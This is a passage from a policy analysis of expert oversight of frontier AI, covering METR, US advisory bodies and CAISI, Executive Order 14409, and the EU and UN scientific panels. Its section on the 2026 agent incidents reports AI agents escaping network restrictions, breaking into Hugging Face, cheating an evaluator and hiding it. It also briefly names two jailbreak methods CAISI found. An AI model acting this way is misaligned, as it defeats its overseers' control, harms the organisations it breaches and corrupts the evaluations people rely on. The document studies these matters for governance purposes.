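A reviewer who takes no money can still depend on a company for access. Primack and von Hippel found that government advisers often kept quiet to protect their access, and METR could not have written its November assessment without Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's survey, exposed its miscount and questioned whether the company has already crossed its own threshold. METR's access grew during the same period, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement or choose a less critical reviewer. The trust would have to approve the replacement for a review under the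 policy, but not for voluntary work, which is most of what METR has done so far.

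## United States government advice on frontier AI

METR can examine Anthropic's models only with the company's permission. The United States government also tests frontier models before release with the companies' consent, but it mostly uses its own employees. It takes advice from outsiders too, but most of the advisers it has chosen are company executives.

### The Homeland Security board of 2024

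President Biden's AI order of October 2023 told the Department of Homeland Security to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The board would advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airports. In April 2024 the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, named 22 members:

- Ten led technology businesses, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.
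- Three led an airline, an oil company and an arms maker.
- Three were public officials: the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and Biden's science adviser.
- Six came from universities, civil rights groups and research organisations. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only professor of computer science.

The executives understood the technology and could carry out the board's advice in their own companies, but they were unlikely to recommend rules that would be expensive for those companies.

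In November 2024 the department published a framework it had written with the board. It suggested that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. Every recommendation was voluntary. The leading developers already ran such tests, so the framework probably changed little for them, though it may have helped infrastructure operators with less experience of AI.

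The board lasted nine months. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. He also dismissed a panel that was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies, which suggests he had not singled out the AI board. Trump rescinded Biden's order the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither step needed congressional approval.

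### The president's council

Trump then set up his own version of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a successor to the committee that Nixon abolished. The White House describes the members as the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology" (*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026).

Trump named the first 13 members in March 2026. Eight of them had a substantial financial interest in AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Huang had leading roles or large stakes in companies that develop frontier models. Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Michael Dell came from companies that sell chips, servers or computing power to AI developers. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies. Of the 13, only the physicist John Martinis was known mainly for university research,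 whereas 11 of the 18 members of Eisenhower's committee were physicists.

Team B's sponsors picked people for their known views, but a council drawn largely from one industry can lean in one direction even without such screening. However, these members do not all want the same rules, because Nvidia sells chips to companies that compete with Google and Meta.

The council now has a specific question about AI risk to answer. On September 29, 2026, Trump announced an accord under which top AI companies would "self-police" (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). The White House created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry it out with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders create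 a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards.

At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force commissioned a report from the council. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last could include loss of control. The task force has 120 days to do its work, which would end in mid-February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

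The council can therefore report before the task force makes its recommendations. If it publishes the report, the Federal Advisory Committee Act will require a formal response to Congress within a year. But some members will be assessing risks from their own companies' models.

### Testing at the Commerce Department

The government gets its most direct technical knowledge of frontier AI from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its experts are government staff, and it has no outside panel whose members could resign in protest or publish a dissent.

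CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, giving the government access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so its staff could see what a model could do without them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to match Trump's policies.

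This access has led to at least some changes. In tests with Anthropic, CAISI found that a user could get around a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had reviewed the request, or by substituting characters. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses. The fixes are good evidence that CAISI influenced a product's design, but Anthropic had good reason to make them and did not have to postpone anything.

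There is less evidence that CAISI affects larger decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but points out that neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to it. The agreements also did not require CAISI to make its findings public. A CNN report carried by KEYT put its budget at less than $15 million a year and its staff at about 30. The think tank IFP wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year and let CAISI advise senior officials directly.

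CAISI's leaders also have little job security. In 2026 the government removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His past employment could still have affected his judgement, but a rule against hiring people who have worked for frontier AI companies would exclude almost everyone who has worked on frontier models.

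In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which gives the center's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Closer contact with the White House could give technical staff more influence, as it did for Eisenhower's advisers. It also makes it easier for political officials to shape an assessment before anyone else sees it.

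### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the main technical decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

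The NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director must consult several other officials but need not consult outside scientists. Companies can volunteer to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

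Officials finished the detailed rules in early August and decided not to publish them. The news site Axios obtained an outline from people who had attended or heard about White House meetings, in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

| Subject | What the order says | What Axios reported about the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with no clear definition of either condition |
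| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |
| Protection of the model | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure requirements | Secure storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs |

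The rules exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Huang, who favours open models, met Trump the week before the White House presented the rules to companies, and that Nvidia staff attended the meetings. Nobody has shown that Huang's visit caused the exclusion. Officials could have had other reasons, such as the government's inability to recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

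A company may use a model internally for months before it is close to release, so the government would review it too late to advise on that use. The threshold concerns cyberattacks, but a model could be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

### How voluntary the review is

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, says Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid breaking the directive. The shutdown lasted 19 days.

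The dispute was partly about whether a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, was a serious security flaw. An outside panel with access to the model could have tested the jailbreak and explained how much it helped an attacker. Instead, the government and the company argued about it directly and then began working on a method for judging how severe such flaws are.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news", and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after Anthropic's experience, no company could treat such a request as voluntary. The organisation often criticises Trump, but the order of events supports its argument. OpenAI changed a planned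 launch two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market.

The government can therefore influence a release decision far more than any panel in this history has. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that influence comes from its experts' findings and how much from political or commercial concerns.

### The dispute over secrecy

Security is a good reason to keep the tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the tests which attack methods most worried the United States. Companies may be more willing to hand over unreleased models if they trust the government to protect their secrets, although the Congressional Research Service warns that storing so much sensitive information in federal systems would attract hackers.

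These reasons apply less well to the framework, which is not classified. A White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers complained that they did not know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of groups from the left and the right that wants the text published.

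In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review powerful models and keep some test details secret. She points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the levels of encryption strength and computer performance that trigger a review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A similar public threshold for AI would be harder to write, because no single number measures how dangerous a model is. Training compute is easy to measure, but later training can make a model more capable while adding little compute. De Mooy therefore suggests using a public number only to decide which models need a closer look.

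By August about 100 organisations had early access to some models, but the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. De Mooy fears that independent researchers and small companies will never be able to negotiate for a place. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the public will not get its usual chance to comment on the criteria.

Work that used to be partly public has also become more secret. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Some officials wanted to move all the testing to the NSA. Others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

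As in 1949, secrecy favours those who already have access to the president, who now include the heads of the companies under review. Independent scientists cannot object that a threshold is too high or a test is badly designed if the details are kept from them. But the government could consult them and still keep its tests classified. JASON's members have security clearances and have studied nuclear warheads for decades, and the order allows officials to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate".

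The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A similar lawsuit over Garwin's report on the supersonic airliner succeeded only after Congress had voted.

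### The National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine still provide the kind of public scientific advice that the NSA review lacks. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists 2025 reports on AI in biotechnology and on the future of work, and a quicker consultation on cybersecurity in 2026. The cybersecurity experts concluded that AI would increase risks in the near term but could strengthen defences in the long run, given investment and coordination.

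Anyone can read and criticise these studies. But the academies have no right to examine an unreleased model or the NSA's test results, and the government does not have to wait for their advice before acting. The academies are better able to inform legislation than to judge whether a company should release a particular model next month.

### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stricter system in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his plan, Congress would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

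The plan would fill an important gap in Executive Order 14409. Evaluators inside a company could examine a model as the company's staff began using it, and the waiting period would give them time to report before the model helped build a successor. The plan would also give outside evaluators a legal right of access, which METR does not have at Anthropic.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 Axios article. He objects that leading companies would benefit from rules they had helped to write. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But the most burdensome parts of the plan, the waiting period and the power to block training, would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.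 The plan would protect these companies from competition mainly if it also covered much weaker developers.

The power to block training also raises concerns about abuse. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use control over releases to punish one company and favour another, and wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court. De Mooy suggests that when the government reviews a model before release, it should give written reasons and let the release go ahead after a fixed deadline unless the government can cite a specific legal power to stop it. Both safeguards would fit into Amodei's plan, although automatic approval at a deadline could let a dangerous model through if evaluators ran out of time.

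Congress would also have to decide who appoints the evaluators. A company could choose lenient evaluators or end their access, which is a reason to have the government appoint them. Burns's removal from CAISI after four days suggests that government evaluators would also need legal protection against dismissal.

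## The European and United Nations panels after the 2026 agent incidents

In the first half of 2026, the European Union and the United Nations each appointed a large panel of outside experts and published the members' names. The American government, by contrast, tests frontier models with its own staff and keeps many of the rules secret. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and both panels considered the incidents. The European panel advises a regulator that can demand documents and fine companies, while the UN panel can only publish its findings.

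### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers May to July, when OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of Hugging Face's.

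Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests, although press accounts of the European inquiry mention only three organisations.

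Most of the evidence about what went wrong was inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments, so the panels depended heavily on what the companies chose to disclose or what a regulator could make them hand over.

### How Europe chose its panel

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate the companies that make these models and fine them up to 3 percent of their yearly sales.

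The act also provides for a scientific panel to support the AI Office. Like the reactor safety committee after 1957, the panel is set up by law, so the Commission cannot simply close it after an unwelcome report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must be citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each EU member state and each of the other three countries can have at most three members, and should have at least one if a suitable candidate applies.

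National quotas can exclude a better candidate, and governments may try to fill the places with people they favour. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner, who had worked on the AI Act negotiations as an adviser in the European Parliament, urged the Commission not to trust national recommendations blindly and to look for the best experts, including people from outside Europe.

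The Commission filled all 60 places and announced the appointments on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's list of members includes 11 from countries outside the four-fifths quota, among them Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel. Most of the 60 members work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair.

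*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's warnings for a year, until the Commission's full powers took effect in August 2026. But the panel's members were appointed only two months before that date, after OpenAI's agents had begun getting past their restrictions in May.

### What happens when the panel raises an alarm

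The panel's strongest formal power is a warning called a qualified alert. The procedure has five steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do so on their own initiative, without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. They must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at the level of the whole Union, or that it meets the act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level.
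3. At least a simple majority of the members must approve the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office with its reasons, the relevant facts and the company's contact details.
5. After informing a board of national representatives, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures.

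An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk. The company then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Such an alert matters most for a new or unusual model that the AI Office has overlooked, and adds little for a leading model that already has this classification.

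The law is less clear about how strongly an alert binds the Commission. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, in the act's introduction, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But the operative text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. A recital helps readers interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. An alert is therefore probably not a formal trigger, because the Commission could receive one and do nothing.

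An alert would still be awkward to ignore if people knew about it, because a majority of the Commission's own advisers would have put a specific suspicion in writing, with evidence. The panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". However, the AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, so the regulator would help decide how much the public learned about a warning it had failed to act on.

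### Asking for evidence

Panel members cannot demand anything from a company directly. A rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, can ask the Commission to send the company a request for information. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, must support this, and the rapporteur must explain why the panel needs the information.

The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request. The rapporteur and the contributors working on the same task must declare how they will use the answers and keep them safe before the AI Office passes them on.

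There are good reasons for these limits. Details of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the attack, and 60 people with jobs at universities and other organisations are harder to monitor than a few officials. But the limits make it harder to issue an informed alert. The rules provide for a rapporteur and two contributors on each task. If only those three had seen a company's documents, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence.

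The Commission also appoints the rapporteurs, after consulting the chair. Members who start work on an alert by themselves may therefore need the Commission's cooperation before they can ask for a company's documents. They would also work unpaid, since under the rules rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

Members have two other ways to gather evidence. Any three can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with companies or other interested groups, and the secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions. The Commission can also appoint panel members of its choosing to evaluate a model on its behalf, which might give them access closer to what METR has at Anthropic.

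### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its new powers before the panel had commented publicly on the incidents. In late August it asked more than 30 AI companies, including Chinese start-ups, about their safety and security measures. In a Reuters interview published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the panel's recommendations would help inform how companies evaluate their models.

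On October 9 Virkkunen attended a special meeting of the panel about the loss-of-control incidents. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen's opening remarks described the first requests to companies, which covered, among other topics, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

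OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises, the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the panel had contributed questions to these requests since the October meeting. The two companies had to answer three main questions:

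- What were all the instances in which their models had breached containment?
- Did any of them affect the EU?
- What had the companies changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result?

This is modest evidence of the panel's influence. The Commission confirms that the panel contributed, but does not say which questions came from the panel or what the AI Office would have asked without it. Any competent investigator would probably have asked whether the EU was affected. The first question may prove more useful, because it covers incidents that the companies had not made public. A company's initial disclosures can easily be incomplete, as Anthropic's late discovery of its own cases showed.

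The panel met in person for the first time on November 23, in Brussels. In the morning, the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. In the afternoon, they discussed the scope of their first projects, on subjects including model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still planning much of its work. The Commission's account of the meeting doesn't mention members seeing the replies from OpenAI or Anthropic.

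On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, and no qualified alert had become public.

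The Commission may also lack the authority to punish the companies. The AI Act exempts research, and the breaches happened while the companies were training and testing their models. Lawyers have questioned whether the act applies to such work. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and Virkkunen has said that the act covers a model's entire life cycle.

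In this dispute, the panel can explain how dangerous an escape was and whether an ordinary precaution would have prevented it, but lawyers and eventually judges will have to decide where research ends. So far, the Commission has acted without needing an alert. An alert would be more valuable if the AI Office missed a danger or came under political pressure to leave a company alone, but nobody has yet tested the system under those conditions.

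### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025, following a recommendation by an earlier group of advisers, who had concluded that international talks on AI lacked a shared factual basis. Minkara (2026), of the UN's Washington information centre, reports that the assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, for terms that run until February 2029. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

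The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, describes the panel's job as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. The panel's work should be relevant to policy without telling governments which policy to adopt. It publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on new developments. It does not cover military uses of AI.

The UN panel cannot make a company answer questions. It can examine published research, invite people to share what they know and draw on other investigations. Unlike the European panel, it cannot ask a regulator to demand documents, because the UN has no AI regulator.

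### The brief of September 2026

The UN panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident on September 21, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's independent investigation, and wider research on similar behaviour. Without METR's investigation, the panel would have depended almost entirely on the two companies for the facts.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, offers two explanations. The first, which the panel calls the default interpretation and the immediate lesson, is that the companies overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The second, which it considers more serious, is that today's training methods may give agents goals nobody intended, leading them to break safety rules they have recognised and hide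 what they have done.

The brief supports the second explanation by describing how training can go wrong. Developers reward a model for a measurable result, such as a high test score. The model may find a way to get the reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also interfere with the process that awards the score, which they call reward tampering. A more capable model can find more loopholes and hide its behaviour better.

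Bengio said that researchers had long expected three conditions to lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had been present together in a real system in the OpenAI incident. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen. It concluded that stopping this incident did not prove that people could control more capable agents.

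That conclusion is cautious and fits the evidence. The incident showed that agents could cause harm without anyone ordering each step, and that people could still stop them. It did not show whether people could stop a much more capable system that was trying to avoid detection.

The brief also examined how industries such as aviation and nuclear power report incidents and arrange independent scrutiny. No single company or country sees enough AI failures to recognise every pattern, so sharing reports could reveal dangers they would otherwise miss. In keeping with its mandate, the panel presented these methods as options and made no recommendations.

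### Did the brief blame the model instead of the company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had presented corporate negligence as a technical mystery. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They saw holding the company legally liable as the remedy. They also asked why the panel had chosen this case for its first brief, because the choice suggested that agents had created a new kind of problem requiring new technical solutions.

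The critics also objected to language that gave the agents human motives, such as a statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. The brief explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but the critics thought it applied this caution inconsistently. They warned that an agent's written reasoning may be plausible text rather than a reliable account of why it acted.

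The warning about motives is useful because a panel that takes an agent's notes too literally could misdiagnose the cause. But there was also evidence of what the agents did. They broke into real systems and changed their behaviour in ways that hid cheating, and investigators can study those actions without deciding whether an agent wanted anything.

The argument about corporate responsibility is also compatible with the panel's findings. OpenAI chose the training method, the test environment and the security around it, and could be liable for all three even if the agents had learned goals that nobody intended. The panel named poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, so the charge that it treated the breach as a mystery seems overstated.

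Liability would not replace the technical work either, because a court would need to know what caused the breach and what precautions a reasonable company would have taken. The brief raised both problems and added that some losses might be too large for one company to pay. The critics' stronger argument is that governments can act on a break-in now, without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

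### What governments did with the brief

The UN panel released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Two days later, France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke to the ambassadors alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

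Bengio said that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions". He rejected the companies' argument that competition forced them to keep going, and called for governments to license frontier AI. This went further than the panel's brief, which had made no recommendations. A co-chair can hold personal views, but governments could easily mistake them for the panel's position when they receive both in the same week.

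The meeting put the panel's subject before some of the world's most powerful governments, but it is weaker evidence that the brief influenced them. The brief probably did not cause the meeting, because a Security Council meeting with three chief executives takes time to arrange and the panel had timed its publication for the same week. The European Commission had already sent its first requests to AI companies about three weeks before the brief appeared. No government has publicly credited the brief with changing a law or a decision about a model.

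The brief may still have a slower effect. Governments without their own AI experts now have a public account of the incident that neither OpenAI nor a rival company wrote. They can use it to question companies or draft rules, though it will be hard to separate the panel's influence from that of the publicity around the breach.

### Ties to companies and their funders

The two panels handle members' financial interests very differently. During their term, members of the European panel cannot be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests that people might reasonably think compromise them, including relevant interests of close relatives, and update their declarations when circumstances change. The Commission publishes each member's declaration and biography, and the AI Office can dismiss members who break the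 rules.

These rules do not bar former employees of AI companies, such as Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI. Publishing members' histories lets outsiders take any lasting loyalties into account.

The UN panel had published no comparable declarations by July, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) examined its first report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The report listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but argued that the panel had asserted its independence without showing how it protected that independence.

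Other international bodies have several ways of doing this:

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes individual declarations in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| UN climate panel | Collects confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews |

Tucker and colleagues preferred full publication because the panel was itself warning about the concentration of power in AI companies. They also wanted a committee that could exclude members from work in which they had a conflict of interest.

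In September, four days after the brief appeared, Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

A link to a donor is less direct than a job at OpenAI, and its effect is harder to predict. A donor who has invested in an AI company could gain from a lenient assessment, though the September brief was hardly lenient towards OpenAI. The same donor might also fund research on catastrophic AI risks, which could encourage a panel to give those risks more attention than other harms. Tucker and colleagues had already noticed that the preliminary report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophe, matching the research interests of some prominent members. They wanted the panel to explain how it ranked its topics,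 but did not question those members' integrity.

The reported conflicts strengthen the case for publishing declarations of interest, because readers cannot judge a tie that was never disclosed and the panel's authority depends almost entirely on whether people trust it. They do not show that the brief's findings are wrong, and readers can compare its account with METR's investigation and the companies' disclosures.

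A panel can depend on developers for evidence even when it does not depend on them for money. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the preliminary report warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. A panel without access to company records cannot avoid this completely, but it could state which claims only a company has checked and lower its confidence accordingly.

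### Ties to governments

The European panel is more independent of the companies than of the regulator it advises. The Commission appoints the members, confirms the chair, assigns many of the tasks and decides whether to renew each expert after two years. It can decline to renew a critic, but it cannot dismiss one merely for giving unwelcome advice, because a member's term can end early only if they resign or fail to meet duties such as independence and confidentiality. The panel's dependence on the Commission makes cooperation easier while the panel and the AI Office share the same aims, but it would matter more if the panel thought the office was protecting a company.

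The UN panel depends on governments in a different way. The Secretary-General proposed its members and the General Assembly appointed them. The panel's secretariat is part of a UN office with its own views on technology policy, though the panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to be more separate from the secretariat and to be financed through a common fund, so that no government's donation paid for a particular report. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

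Governments have a much larger role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which people often suggest as a model for AI. Scientists write its long assessments, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In 2014, for example, governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from one summary. The figures remained in the scientists' full report, which far fewer people read.

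Line-by-line approval commits governments to a summary, because a government that has accepted every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary later as foreign or activist science. The process also forces scientists to explain their findings clearly to people who may dislike them. But it gives each government a chance to weaken sentences that embarrass it, and the pressure for consensus can hide disagreement among experts.

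The model of climate assessments is harder to apply to AI because a full assessment cycle takes about five to seven years, whereas frontier models change within months. The UN panel published its OpenAI brief quickly because it did not need governments to approve the text, but this also meant that no government had committed itself to the findings.

The International AI Safety Report is meant to involve governments while leaving scientists in control of its content. Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain agreed to start it, and Bengio chairs it. About 30 countries nominate experts who advise on the report, but Bengio and the writers decide what it says. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the organisations that have reviewed drafts. Governments and companies can therefore correct errors and raise objections, but they have no veto.

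| Body | Who chooses the experts | Government control over the text | Evidence from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European panel | The Commission | The secretariat can withhold confidential material | Can ask the AI Office to obtain it |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No UN approval | Relies on publication and cooperation |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writing team, with advisers nominated by governments | Comments but no veto | Relies on publication and cooperation |
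| UN climate panel | A bureau elected by governments, mostly from their nominees | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Relies mainly on published research |

As a compromise, governments could approve a short summary of a large assessment every few years, while scientists published briefs on urgent incidents without their approval. But a government unhappy with a brief could retaliate when it next approved a summary or voted on appointments.

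The AI bodies also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and belongs to the European panel. Markus Anderljung, another member of the European panel, informally reviewed the safety report. Shared members can carry information quickly between bodies, as they did among the American science advisers of the 1960s. But when all three bodies warn about the same danger, governments should not treat the warnings as fully independent.
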